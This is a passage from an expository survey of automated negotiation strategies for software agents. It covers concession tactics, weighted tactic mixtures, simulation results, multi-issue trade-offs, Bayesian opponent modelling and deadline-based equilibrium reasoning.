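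Lee and Chang tested imitation of whole deals in 26,244 simulated two-issue cases, with different weights and shapes of utility function. Both sides could accept any value on either issue, so every failure came from the tactics. Pairs of agents that copied absolute amounts reached a deal in only 58% of cases, and pairs that copied percentages did so in 77%. Pairs with at least one time-dependent agent almost always reached a deal. Lee and Chang suggest that each side sometimes judged the other's concessions too small and retaliated, but they did not test this explanation.

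When the two agents that copied amounts agreed, they took 28 rounds on average out of a possible 200, and each got a utility of about 0.63. If failed negotiations count as 0, the average utility falls to 0.37. Two Boulware agents always agreed and got about 0.62 each, but they needed 166 rounds.

When an imitator copies percentage changes in utility, the bias now works against it whether it is the buyer or the seller. Each agent rates its own offers highly and the opponent's offers poorly, so the imitator always has the higher figure. Suppose the two agents' utilities always add up to 1, and each agent values its own opening offer at 0.9 and the opponent's at 0.1. Because the product stays constant, an imitator that starts copying at once ends up with √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 and the opponent with 0.7.

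### Mixing tactics with a matrix of weights

An agent does not have to choose between watching the clock and watching its opponent. Faratin and colleagues describe a server that counts its time-dependent tactic three times as heavily as its imitative one, which means weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose the server last asked for £25 and its time curve now gives £24. The client has just raised its offer by £2, so imitation gives £23. The server asks for

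0.75 × £24 + 0.25 × £23 = £23.75

If the client had not moved, imitation would have given £25 and the server would have asked for £24.25. The client's £2 concession therefore lowered the server's price by an extra 50p, a quarter of what a pure imitator would have conceded. But the server keeps conceding even when the client does not.

With several issues, the weights form a matrix with one row per issue and one column per tactic. Each row holds the weights the agent uses to average the tactics' proposals for that issue. Matos and colleagues give an example with two issues and six tactics:

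| | Boulware | Conceder | Resource-dependent | Relative | Random absolute | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Issue 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

This agent mostly holds firm on the first issue and concedes early on the second. If it gives the first issue more weight, the matrix makes it concede where it loses less utility, although it still has no information about the opponent's preferences.

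Sierra and colleagues call each column a tactic, meaning a rule that computes a value for an issue from a single criterion, such as time or the opponent's last move. They reserve the word strategy for the rule that changes the matrix during the negotiation:

new matrix = f(current matrix, mental state)

The mental state is whatever the agent knows or wants at that moment, including the time left. The simplest strategy uses a matrix of zeros and ones that never changes, so the agent applies one fixed tactic to each issue. Most later researchers use "strategy" more loosely to mean any complete way of negotiating.

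A weight matrix that changes during the negotiation can combine the strengths of both families. An agent might start with most of the weight on imitation, so that an opponent gains little by waiting, and shift it to a time curve as the deadline approaches. If the time curve has all the weight at the deadline, the agent offers its reservation value at that point. Two such agents bargaining over one issue, with overlapping ranges and equal deadlines, would be certain to agree, as two purely time-dependent agents are.

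A buyer negotiating with several sellers keeps a separate matrix for each, and through the same mechanism, what happens with one seller can change the matrix it uses with another. For example, a good offer from one seller might lead the buyer to put more weight on Boulware with the rest. In their early work on concrete strategies, Sierra and colleagues also considered how fast the opponent was conceding, whether its concessions were speeding up, and how the two agents were related, for example as members of the same company.

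They left open which weights to use and when to change them. The 1998 experiments tested each tactic only on its own. Matos and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for good weights, but each agent kept the same weights throughout a negotiation.

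## The first experiments: which tactics did best, and when

The formulas alone do not show which tactic an agent should use, because the result also depends on the opponent's tactic, both deadlines, both opening offers and the overlap between the two price ranges. Faratin and colleagues judged that too many variables interact to settle the question by theory, so they ran simulations. In each one, a client (the buyer of a service) and a server (the seller) negotiated over price alone, each using a single tactic throughout.

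### Nine groups of tactics in random settings

The researchers took three groups of tactics from each family so that no family would dominate the pool. The time-dependent groups were Boulware, linear and Conceder. They used the exponential curve for Boulware and the polynomial for Conceder, the more extreme choice in each case. In the resource-dependent groups, the resource was the number of messages, and the groups differed in how long a negotiation counted as reasonable. The imitative groups were relative, random absolute and averaged tit-for-tat, all set to start copying as early as possible.

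Each random setting fixed the agents' deadlines, opening offers and price limits. The two agents could have different deadlines, but their price ranges always overlapped, so a deal was always possible. The researchers paired every client tactic with every server tactic, giving 81 pairings per setting. They averaged the results over two hundred settings with long deadlines and two hundred with short ones. In their illustrative plots, a long deadline is 60 ticks of the clock and a short one is 10.

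An agent's utility was the share of its own price range that it kept. A failed negotiation and a deal at the agent's limit both scored 0, so the researchers also reported the share of negotiations that ended in a deal and the average utility of those deals.

They then adjusted utility for the cost of communication, which they set at

cost = tanh(number of messages × tax rate)

This cost rises with every message but never exceeds 1. At a tax rate of 0.01, for example, 10 messages cost 0.10 and 100 messages cost 0.76.

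Finally, they compared each result with what the agents would have got by revealing their true limits and splitting the overlap evenly. In the earlier example, the client will pay up to £20 and the server will accept as little as £17, so the even split is £18.50. In the main experiments, the two price ranges coincided, so an even split was worth 0.5 to each side. The two utilities added up to 1 in every deal, so a tactic could average more than 0.5 only if its opponents averaged less.

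### Two sources of bias

In the first runs, clients did better than servers, partly because percentage imitation biased the results in their favour and partly because the client always opened the negotiation. Percentage imitation helped even the clients that did not imitate, because all of them negotiated with servers that did.

For the remaining experiments, the researchers chose at random which side made the first offer but kept the imitative tactics in the pool. The main results are therefore free of the first-mover effect but still contain the bias from percentage imitation.

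### Predictions and results

| Experiment | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long deadlines, utility | Firm tactics make fewer deals but earn more overall | Linear and similar tactics earned most |
| Long deadlines, messages | Long talks leave little utility after the charge | Boulware sent the most messages and fell below Conceder after the charge |
| Short deadlines, utility | Tactics that concede fast make more deals and earn more | Conceder overtook Boulware, but linear still came first |
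| Short deadlines, messages | Short talks keep the charge low | Agents sent fewer messages and paid less |
| Opening offers, long deadlines | A server that opens high earns more | Confirmed |

With long deadlines, the linear tactic and the two slower resource-dependent tactics did best. Only these tactics had an average utility that approached or exceeded that of the even split. The imitative tactics were close behind, followed by Boulware. Conceder and the fastest resource-dependent tactic did worst.

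Boulware did not do best overall, although Faratin and colleagues had expected it to. It earned a high utility when it reached a deal, but it reached far fewer deals than the other tactics. For example, an agent that gets 0.8 in half of its negotiations and nothing in the rest would average 0.4, while one that gets 0.5 in nine out of ten would average 0.45.

The researchers blamed the very low β values they had chosen, which made their Boulwares concede very little until just before the deadline. Discrete clock ticks may have made this worse. An agent on the exponential curve with β = 0.1, κ = 0.1 and a deadline of 60 ticks has conceded only 22% of its range at tick 59, and it gives up the other 78% at tick 60. If tick 60 is the opponent's turn, the agent never makes that last offer. Boulwares with somewhat higher β did better, and the researchers concluded that the best pace of concession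 lies within a limited range.

The imitative tactics never beat the best of the other tactics, although they sometimes equalled it. Their advantage was consistency, since they ranked about third or fourth with both long and short deadlines, while most other tactics changed rank considerably.

Short deadlines reduced both the number of deals and the average utility for most tactics. Only Conceder came close to its earlier share of deals. The slower resource-dependent tactics did badly because their concessions depend on the number of messages exchanged and not on the deadline. With κ = 0 and one message per tick, an agent with μ = 5 has conceded 61% of its range after ten ticks, and an agent with μ = 20 has conceded only 14%. These slower tactics and Boulware also lowered the other tactics' results, since every tactic had to negotiate with them.

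Despite this, the linear tactic again earned the most. Faratin and colleagues therefore recommended a linear tactic for both long and short deadlines, with imitation as the second choice.

In the experiment on opening offers, both agents had the same long deadline and the client always opened low. A server that opened near its highest price earned more than one that opened near its lowest. When the server opened high, the two agents earned about the same amount but needed many rounds to agree. When it opened low, its first offer was often acceptable to the client, which took most of the gain.

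Boulware servers that opened high also reached deals less often than servers with other tactics. When they opened low, they reached deals almost as often as the rest, but at worse prices. Boulware servers hardly move until the deadline, so their opening offer largely determines both the chance of a deal and its value.

### How the pool of opponents affects the ranking

Each tactic's score is an average over nine groups of opponents in equal numbers, and a different mix could produce a different winner. The smooth polynomial curves from the earlier section show how. When any price is acceptable, a Boulware with β = 0.2 earns 0.91 against a Conceder with β = 5 and about 0.76 against a linear agent. Suppose, as an extreme case, that two Boulwares always fail to agree. The average utilities are then:

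| Pool | Boulware | Linear | Conceder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 80% Boulware, 10% linear, 10% Conceder | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

Boulware is best in the first pool and the linear tactic is best in the second, although no agent has changed its behaviour. Faratin and colleagues predicted that a population of Boulwares would get very different results from a mixed one, and they planned to study individual pairings next. In a later overview, Jennings and colleagues, including his two 1998 co-authors, wrote that no single approach to automated negotiation is best everywhere.

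The simulations also covered only price, so an agent could not concede on an issue it cared little about in return for a concession on one it valued more. The linear tactic's success therefore does not show how well it would find such trades. Lee and Chang later ran their two-issue simulations partly to address this limitation.

### Evolving tactics and mixtures

The opponents in these experiments did not adapt. Matos and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to let buyers and sellers adapt to each other. This search method scores a population of candidates, favours the best and recombines them over many generations. They started with 100 random buyers and 100 random sellers, who bargained over three issues.

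A string of numbers encoded each agent's deadline, its acceptable range on each issue, the settings of its tactics and the weights for combining them. The tactics were Boulware, Conceder, one resource-dependent tactic and the three forms of tit-for-tat. In one example from the paper, an agent has a deadline of 5 and accepts values from 10 to 100 on the first issue. For that issue, its Boulware tactic has β = 0.02, its Conceder tactic β = 20, and its averaged tit-for-tat looks back over four moves. Only the tactic settings and weights could evolve, because the deadline and ranges defined the negotiation problem.

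In each generation, every buyer negotiated with every seller, and each agent received a score for every negotiation:

fitness = utility of the deal − utility of the equal-score deal − 0.1 × number of messages

The equal-score deal is the one that buyer and seller rate equally, which Matos and colleagues call the Nash equilibrium point. The first term was 0 if the talks failed.

The algorithm selected each parent by drawing two agents at random and keeping the fitter one. The best agent passed unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm produced the others by swapping sections of the parents' strings and occasionally replacing a number with a random one. It stopped when the population had settled or after 100 generations.

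Ten messages reduced an agent's fitness by 1.0, the utility of the best possible deal, so an agent could reach a good deal and still have negative fitness. The scores therefore reward speed much more than utility alone would.

In the first set of experiments, all buyers used one family of tactics and all sellers used one family. The table shows each family's average fitness in the final populations, across the six families it faced.

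| Tactic | Buyers, short deadline | Sellers, short deadline | Buyers, long deadline | Sellers, long deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.66 | −0.79 |
| Conceder | −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.41 | −0.42 |
| Resource-dependent | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.36 | −0.41 |
| Relative tit-for-tat | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.42 | −0.46 |
| Random absolute tit-for-tat | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.42 | −0.48 |
| Averaged tit-for-tat | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.59 |

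The resource-dependent tactic came first in all four columns. It conceded little early and more as messages accumulated, so it could take advantage of softer opponents and still reach a deal. With short deadlines, resource-dependent buyers facing Conceder sellers scored 0.14, better than the equal-score deal even after deducting for their messages. The tactic's lead over Conceder almost disappeared with long deadlines, when Conceders conceded more slowly and resource-dependent agents had to concede more as the talks went on.

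Boulware came last in all four columns, although it often did better than the opponent it was facing. With short deadlines, Boulware buyers scored −0.19 against Conceder sellers, who scored −0.53. But failed negotiations lowered both sides' scores, and two populations of Boulwares with long deadlines scored −1.04 and −1.09.

Evolution also changed the tactics' parameters. With short deadlines, Conceders facing Boulware or resource-dependent opponents became firmer by lowering their β. Resource-dependent agents became firmer by raising μ. Tit-for-tat agents tended to look further and further back, until most negotiations ended before they could copy anything. In those negotiations they followed their substitute rule, a Conceder curve that was fairly tough in such short talks. Their scores in the short-deadline columns therefore mostly reflect a time-dependent tactic, and imitation began to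 matter only when deadlines were long.

In the second set of experiments, agents could combine all six tactics, with different weights for each issue. Matos and colleagues report that the populations always settled on similar weights, even from very different starting points. The average final weights were:

| | Boulware | Conceder | Resource-dependent | Relative | Random absolute | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
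| Issue 1 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Issue 2 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Issue 3 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Matos and colleagues concluded that no tactic dominated, citing an average weight of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The average is uninformative, because six weights that sum to 1 must average one-sixth. The weights in the table also vary about twice as much as the reported standard deviation suggests. Conceder has the largest weight on every issue and Boulware the smallest, as one would expect when each message carries a large penalty.

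Buyers that combined tactics had an average fitness of −0.26 with short deadlines and −0.27 with long ones, while the average for Conceder buyers fell from −0.26 to −0.41. Matos and colleagues took this as evidence that mixtures cope better with different conditions. The comparison is not quite fair, because the mixed buyers faced mixed sellers and the Conceder buyers faced sellers that each used a single family of tactics. With short deadlines, resource-dependent buyers did better than mixed buyers, averaging −0.05.

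These agents bargained over three issues but set each issue's value separately. Matos and colleagues did not measure whether the evolved agents conceded on the issues their opponents valued most.

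## Which issue to concede: weights and trade-offs, 2002 to 2009

Agents that apply the same concession curve to every issue never propose the deal p = 0, d = 1, which gives each side 0.7 in the running example. All their offers have p = d and are worth 1 − p to the buyer and p to the seller. Social welfare is therefore 1 for any β, compared with 1.4 under the deal they never propose.

### What a trade between issues is worth

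A target utility leaves open which issue the buyer concedes on. At a target of 0.7, three of its possible offers compare as follows:

| Buyer's offer | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
|---|---|---|
| p = 3/7, d = 0 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| p = 0.3, d = 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| p = 0, d = 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

All the offers worth 0.7 to the buyer form an equal-utility curve, which economists call an indifference curve. Here it is the straight line 0.7p + 0.3d = 0.3. A trade-off is a move along this curve. If the buyer accepts later delivery in return for a lower price, the seller's utility can rise from 0.13 to 0.70 while the buyer's stays at 0.7.

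How much there is to gain depends on how far the two sides' weights differ. If the buyer puts a weight of w on price and the seller a weight of v, with the rest on delivery, social welfare is

1 + (w − v)(d − p)

The highest possible total is therefore 1 plus the difference between the two sides' weights on price. It is 1.4 in the example, but would be only 1.1 if the weights were 0.55 and 0.45. If the weights are equal, every deal adds up to 1, and bargaining over two issues is no different from bargaining over one. With more issues, the total is highest when each issue goes entirely to the side that gives it more weight, provided scores are linear and the two sides want opposite things.

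Negotiators can sometimes create such a gap by splitting one issue into two. Tykhonov (2010), in *Designing Generic and Efficient Negotiation Strategies*, retells the story of two people who have to share a kilo of cherries. As long as they bargain over grams, every cherry one gets is lost to the other. But if one wants only the kernels to fill bed-heaters and the other wants only the flesh for pies, both can get everything they want.

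### Searching for an offer the opponent will like

A buyer that knew the seller's weights could calculate the best offer on its curve. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, designed a method for agents that do not know their opponent's weights. They reasoned that the opponent would accept its own last offer, so a similar offer has a reasonable chance of being accepted. Among all offers that give the agent the same utility as its own last offer, it sends the one most similar to the opponent's last offer.

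The similarity between a candidate z and the opponent's offer y is a weighted sum over the issues:

Sim(z, y) = v₁Sim₁(z₁, y₁) + … + vₙSimₙ(zₙ, yₙ)

Each vⱼ is the agent's guess at the weight the opponent puts on issue j, and the guesses sum to 1. For a numerical issue, similarity can be 1 minus the distance between the two values on a scale from 0 to 1. For colour, Faratin and colleagues score each colour for warmth, luminosity and visibility and take a weighted average of how close two colours are on each. For someone who cares mainly about warmth, yellow and red have a similarity of 0.83, and yellow and violet 0.27.

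Rather than list every offer on the curve, the agent works its way there from the opponent's offer:

1. It calculates how much more its own last offer is worth to it than the opponent's, and divides the difference into equal steps.
2. It generates a number of candidates, each worth one step more to it than the current offer, by splitting the gain at random among the issues.
3. It keeps the candidate most similar to the opponent's offer.
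4. It repeats this from the new candidate until it reaches its target.

On average, the running time grows only in proportion to the number of issues.

The paper illustrates a single step with a car dealer who has offered a green car for £27,000 in ten weeks. The customer wants a yellow one for £21,000 at once. The search produces three candidates worth the same to the dealer: yellow for £28,132 in five weeks, red for £26,568 in twelve, and violet for £28,506 in seven. Their similarity scores are 0.839, 0.828 and 0.751, so the dealer offers the yellow car. The dealer does not know whether the customer will pay £1,132 more than the earlier offer for a preferred colour and a shorter wait.

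The next table applies the method to the running example. The buyer last offered p = d = 0.3 and the seller p = d = 0.8. Each guesses that the other weights the issues equally. The calculation finds the most similar offer exactly instead of by random search.

| | p | d | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's last offer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Seller's last offer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
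| Buyer's first trade-off | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Seller's trade-off | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Buyer's second trade-off | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The buyer starts from the seller's offer and has to gain 0.5 in utility. Because price matters more to the buyer, a change in price gains more than an equal change in delivery. The buyer therefore cuts the price, which keeps the offer closer to the seller's, and leaves delivery at the 0.8 the seller asked for. The seller applies the same reasoning to delivery.

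They still have no deal, because the seller's target is 0.8 and the buyer's offer gives the seller 0.7. One of them has to concede, but the seller now has to lower its target only to 0.7. To accept the buyer's original offer, it would have had to go down to 0.3.

### How accurate the guess has to be

The agent in this example found the best trade despite guessing the weights wrongly. With linear scores, an agent does best to demand more on issues where the ratio of its guess of the opponent's weight to its own weight is low, and to concede where that ratio is high. With two issues, the buyer makes the right trade as long as it guesses that the seller's weight on price is below its own weight of 0.7. A guess of 0.6 is therefore good enough, even though it reverses the seller's priorities. A guess of 0.9 leads the buyer to offer p = 3/7, d = 0, which cuts the seller's utility from 0.30 to 0.13.

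An agent that assumes equal weights insists on whatever matters most to itself. This fails when the opponent cares even more about the same issue. Suppose the seller actually gives price a weight of 0.9. The buyer's first trade-off in the table then lowers the seller's utility from 0.30 to 0.16. The buyer should instead have offered to pay more for immediate delivery, which would have raised the seller's utility to 0.39.

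Faratin and colleagues tested the effect of the guess on a service contract with four issues. One agent, the player, generated an offer for the other:

| | Price | Quality | Time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's weights | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Opponent's weights | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The player used the opponent's true weights, weights in the right order but with the wrong sizes, equal weights, or random weights. The amount of search also varied, from 5 to 200 candidates per step and from 1 to 40 steps. A control version picked its candidate at random at each step.

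With 5 candidates per step, the new offer was never better for the opponent than the old one, and often worse. With a single step and 100 candidates, only the player that knew the true weights improved its offer. With 40 steps and 100 candidates, the opponent gained, and increasing the number of candidates to 200 added little. Knowing the order of the weights worked about as well as knowing their values. Random weights gave the worst results, so the researchers advised an agent with no information to assume equal weights.

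That advice rests on a favourable case. A player who guesses equal weights would demand quality and time first and give way on penalty and price, as would one who knows the true weights. The two sides' weights also differ so much that the best possible total is 1.60, compared with 1.00 from splitting every issue evenly. The researchers did not test two sides with similar priorities, and they described their results as first approximations from single cases.

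### Combining trades with concessions

Since trade-offs alone may not produce a deal, Faratin and colleagues also tested ways of combining them with the 1998 tactics, which they set to concede readily. A "smart" agent makes trade-offs until the two sides' offers stop getting closer, then lowers its target by 0.05. A "serial" agent alternates between trade-offs and concessions, and a "random" agent chooses between them at random. A "responsive" agent only concedes. All four agents assumed equal weights and had a deadline of 20 offers.

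| Pair | Social welfare | Rounds to a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Smart and smart | above 1.27 | 19 |
| Smart and serial | 1.27 | 14 |
| Serial and serial | 1.18 | 13 |
| Smart and responsive | 1.11 | 14 to 19 |
| Serial and responsive | 1.08 | 12 |
| Random and random | 0.99 | 14 to 19 |

Two smart agents got the best total but used almost all the available time. A smart agent lowers its target when progress stalls, not when the deadline approaches, so the same pair would probably have failed to agree with slightly less time. Each figure comes from a single negotiation, so we can't tell how often the agents would reach agreement.

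The paper argues that rational agents have a reason to adopt trade-offs, and supports this with joint totals. But an agent that acts for its owner needs to know what it will get itself, including when its opponent only concedes. The results of a later tournament, described below, are less encouraging on this point.

### Estimating the opponent's weights

An agent can replace its guess with an estimate based on the opponent's offers. Most methods assume that negotiators give way first on what matters least to them. In the simplest method, the agent starts with equal weights, adds a fixed amount to an issue's weight each time the opponent leaves that issue unchanged from one offer to the next, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose a seller asks for p = 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in turn and keeps d at 1. Delivery stays the same three times, so if the agent adds 0.1 each time, its estimates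 become 0.62 for delivery and 0.38 for price, closer to the true weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

Counting changes ignores their size, which Coehoorn and Jennings used in *Learning an opponent's preferences to make effective multi-issue negotiation tradeoffs*. According to a summary by TU Delft, they estimated weights from the differences between successive concessions, assuming that an opponent makes larger concessions later on. They applied kernel density estimation, which turns scattered observations into a smooth probability curve, and used the resulting weights in the 2002 search.

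Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, estimated both the opponent's weights and which values the opponent prefers on each issue. Their agent considers many hypotheses about the opponent, each consisting of a ranking of the issues by importance and, for every issue, a score that rises with the issue's value, falls with it or peaks in between. With n issues, the issue of rank r, counting up from the least important, gets a weight of 2r/(n(n + 1)), so two issues get 1/3 and 2/3.

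To learn from an offer, the agent needs some idea of what the offer is worth to the opponent. Hindriks and Tykhonov assumed that the opponent starts with its best deal and concedes 0.05 per round, so that its offer in round t should be worth about u′ = 1 − 0.05t. If a hypothesis values the offer at u, the probability of seeing that offer under the hypothesis is proportional to

exp(−(u − u′)² / 2σ²)

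σ reflects how uncertain the agent is about how fast the opponent concedes. Using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's current probability by the likelihood of the opponent's bid under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. It then compares offers that give it the same utility and proposes the one with the highest expected utility for the opponent.

Suppose a buyer already knows that the seller wants a high price and late delivery, and only has to learn which matters more. The seller repeats its opening demand of p = d = 1 until round 4, when it offers p = 0.5, d = 1. That demand is worth 1 to the seller under either ranking, so the buyer learns nothing about the weights from it. In round 4 the buyer expects an offer worth 0.8 to the seller. The actual offer is worth 0.83 if delivery matters more and 0.67 if price does. With σ = 0.1, the buyer's confidence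 that delivery matters more rises from 50% to 70%.

### How the opponent's pace distorts the estimate

Now suppose the seller is firmer and makes the same offer in round 10, when the buyer expects an offer worth only 0.5 to the seller. Because 0.67 is closer to 0.5 than 0.83 is, the buyer wrongly becomes 98% certain that price matters more. It has mistaken a small concession for a large one. A larger σ makes the buyer less sure of the wrong answer but also slows learning. With σ = 0.3, the buyer is 61% sure of the wrong answer if the offer comes in round 10, but only 52% sure of the right one if it comes in round 4.

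Counting unchanged issues has different weaknesses, which can appear even when the seller is not trying to mislead the buyer. A seller that uses the same time curve on both issues changes both in every offer, so the buyer's estimates of their weights stay equal. A Boulware seller that repeats its opening offer also leaves the estimates equal, and the buyer may learn nothing until just before the deadline. The error is worse with a seller that imitates the buyer's concessions issue by issue. When the buyer gives way on delivery, so does the seller, and the buyer concludes that the seller cares little about delivery.

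Hindriks and Tykhonov acknowledged that their assumption about pace is not always realistic, but argued that most agents have to concede at some point to reach a deal. They tested the method on the 2002 service contract. Every agent played the dealer against the same buyer, which used the 2002 trade-off strategy. One of the dealers used ABMP, which concedes on all issues regardless of the opponent's preferences.

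| Dealer's strategy | Dealer's utility | Buyer's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learning | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.59 |
| 2002 trade-offs | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.55 |
| ABMP | 0.64 | 0.56 | 1.20 |

The learning agent almost reached 1.60, the highest total the 2002 weights allow, and telling it in advance which values the buyer preferred did not improve the deal. But learning added only 0.04 to the total the 2002 method achieved with equal weights. Learning made more difference in a job negotiation where employer and employee wanted the same thing on one of five issues. Only the learning agents got close to the efficient frontier there, while the trade-off agent made several moves that left both sides worse off.

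The full method becomes impractical as the number of issues grows. With ten possible score shapes per issue, five issues require 12 million hypotheses. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore built a faster version that learns each weight and each score separately. They tested it on Raiffa's negotiation between the police officers' union and the city, which has ten issues and about 7 million possible deals. Its offers stayed about as close to the frontier as those of the 2002 method, and its final deal was somewhat better. But without prior knowledge of the issues, it made some large moves that hurt both sides.

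### Sorting moves by their effect on both sides

Hindriks and colleagues developed a framework called DANS (Dynamics Analysis of Negotiation Strategies), which can show where an agent wasted value during a negotiation, something the final deal does not reveal. It sorts every move into one of six types by comparing each offer with the same agent's previous one. The researcher needs both sides' utilities to do this, so DANS is for experiments, not for use during a negotiation. The examples below all start from the buyer's offer of p = d = 0.3, worth 0.70 to the buyer and 0.30 to the seller.

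| Type of move | Own utility | Opponent's utility | Example | Buyer, seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortunate | rises | rises | p = 0.1, d = 0.5 | 0.78, 0.38 |
| Nice | same | rises | p = 0, d = 1 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| Concession | falls | rises or same | p = 0.3, d = 0.5 | 0.64, 0.44 |
| Selfish | rises | falls or same | p = 0.2, d = 0.3 | 0.77, 0.27 |
| Unfortunate | falls or same | falls | p = 0.5, d = 0.1 | 0.62, 0.22 |
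| Silent | same | same | p = 0.3, d = 0.3 | 0.70, 0.30 |

A successful trade-off is a nice move. A fortunate move is possible only if the previous offer was inefficient, and it can make up for an earlier mistake. An unfortunate move usually comes from misjudging what the opponent wants.

In 2005, Bosse and Jonker used an earlier version of the classification, with four types, to compare people with ABMP. Hindriks and colleagues report that both mainly made concessions, but people used a wider variety of moves and sometimes made fortunate ones spontaneously. Although people made fewer unfortunate moves, Hindriks and Tykhonov cite the same experiments as evidence that ABMP outperformed people in small domains. Avoiding unfortunate moves is evidently not enough to get a good deal, since an agent can also lose by conceding too much.

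### Trade-offs in a tournament

Hindriks and colleagues then compared ABMP, the smart trade-off strategy of 2002, the Bayesian learner and an agent that made random offers worth at least 0.6 to itself. Each strategy played every other and itself, in both roles, in three domains: the sale of a used car, the 2002 service contract and the police negotiation. The table shows average utility in the first and second role.

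| Strategy | Used car | Service contract | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMP | 0.85, 0.91 | 0.66, 0.65 | 0.67, 0.63 |
| Trade-offs | 0.82, 0.90 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.67, 0.66 |
| Bayesian learning | 0.82, 0.92 | 0.79, 0.82 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| Random | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.60, 0.60 |

On average, the trade-off agent did little better than ABMP, and on the service contract it did no better than the random agent. The random agent benefited from its minimum of 0.6 and from opponents that found good deals for it. The trade-off agent was held back because it depended on its opponent. Two trade-off agents reached a total of 1.56 on the service contract, while a trade-off agent and ABMP reached only 1.17 or 1.14, depending on their roles.

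These results also show that making trade-offs doesn't always benefit the agent that makes them. Against an ABMP opponent on the service contract, another ABMP agent got 0.51 in the first role and 0.59 in the second. A trade-off agent got 0.52 and 0.49, which is almost no gain in the first role and a loss of 0.10 in the second. The Bayesian learner got 0.79 and 0.84 against the same opponent.

The move analysis shows where the trade-off agent went wrong. In the police negotiation, the share of its moves that were unfortunate depended heavily on its opponent:

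| Opponent | Unfortunate moves by the trade-off agent |
|---|---|
| Random | 36–37% |
| ABMP | 27–32% |
| Another trade-off agent | 9–10% |
| Bayesian learner | 2–6% |

Hindriks and colleagues explain that the strategy copies its opponent's offers, so it cannot find efficient deals if those offers are inefficient. In the running example, suppose the buyer makes trade-offs at a constant utility of 0.7, while the seller lowers both demands together, from p = d = 0.8 to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Each time, the most similar offer on the buyer's curve has the delivery date the seller just asked for. The buyer's replies are worth 0.59, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.41 to the seller. The seller accepts the last one because its own next offer would be worth only 0.40 to it.

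The more the seller concedes on delivery, the less the buyer offers on the issue the seller values most. After the first reply, every move the buyer makes is unfortunate, and the two sides end with a total of 1.11 when 1.40 was possible. Better weights would not help, because the most similar offer still has the seller's own delivery date. The Bayesian learner avoids this by looking for the offer with the highest estimated utility for the seller, which can mean offering a later date than the seller has asked for.

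Counting moves can hide this kind of waste. ABMP and the trade-off agent each made about four moves that helped the opponent or counted as concessions for every move that did neither. The Bayesian learner made about six. Hindriks and colleagues therefore also measured how much more utility each offer could have given the opponent without reducing the agent's own. In the running example, the buyer's offer of p = d = 0.3 falls short by 0.4. Average shortfalls across the domains were at most 0.09 for the Bayesian learner, 0.22 for the trade-off agent and 0.42 for ABMP.

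ABMP nevertheless did as well as the others on the used car, where the similarity functions often did not match the opponent's preferences. Preferences about colour, for example, are harder to predict than preferences about price. Trade-offs based on wrong assumptions about the opponent's preferences gave no advantage over plain concessions.

Tykhonov later used the Bayesian model in the Nice Matching Strategy, which decides which issue to concede on separately from how fast to concede. The agent responds to the opponent's moves tit-for-tat, then uses its estimate of the opponent's preferences to find the offer the opponent is most likely to accept. In his tests, it outperformed the existing strategies he compared it with.

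### Many issues and several offers at once

All of these methods rely on additive utility. Without it, an agent may have to check a huge number of deals to find its own equal-utility curve. Ten issues with ten values each give 10 billion deals. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues, 2016) presents an agent for devices such as mobile phones, which cannot search that many. Before the talks, the agent uses a genetic algorithm to collect a varied sample of deals that give it high utility. During the talks, it recombines its own offers with the opponent's to produce new candidates. It did about as well as similarity-based agents that could search every deal, while sampling far fewer deals.

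It also uses a protocol by Lai and colleagues that lets an agent send several offers in one turn. If the buyer in the running example sends all three of its offers worth 0.7 together, the seller can pick p = 0, d = 1. The buyer does not need to estimate the seller's weights, but it does have to include that offer.

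## Equilibrium strategies under deadlines, 2002 to 2006

Two Conceder agents split a price evenly, but either would get a better price by switching to Boulware. They are therefore not in a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. When both agents reason about each other, they mostly stop conceding gradually. Depending on what they know, they either settle on the first offer or concede nothing until a deadline arrives.

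### Reasoning back from the deadline

Suppose a buyer and a seller have three rounds to agree on a price between 0 and 1. The buyer makes the offers in rounds 1 and 3, and the seller makes the offer in round 2. Failure is worth 0 to both, and any deal loses 10% of its value with each round of delay. This gives a discount factor δ of 0.9. Both agents know all of this, so they can work backwards:

1. In round 3, the seller can only accept or get nothing. The buyer would offer a price of 0, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81 to the buyer by then.
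2. In round 2, the seller must therefore offer the buyer 0.81. The two sides have 0.90 to share in that round, so the seller would keep 0.09.
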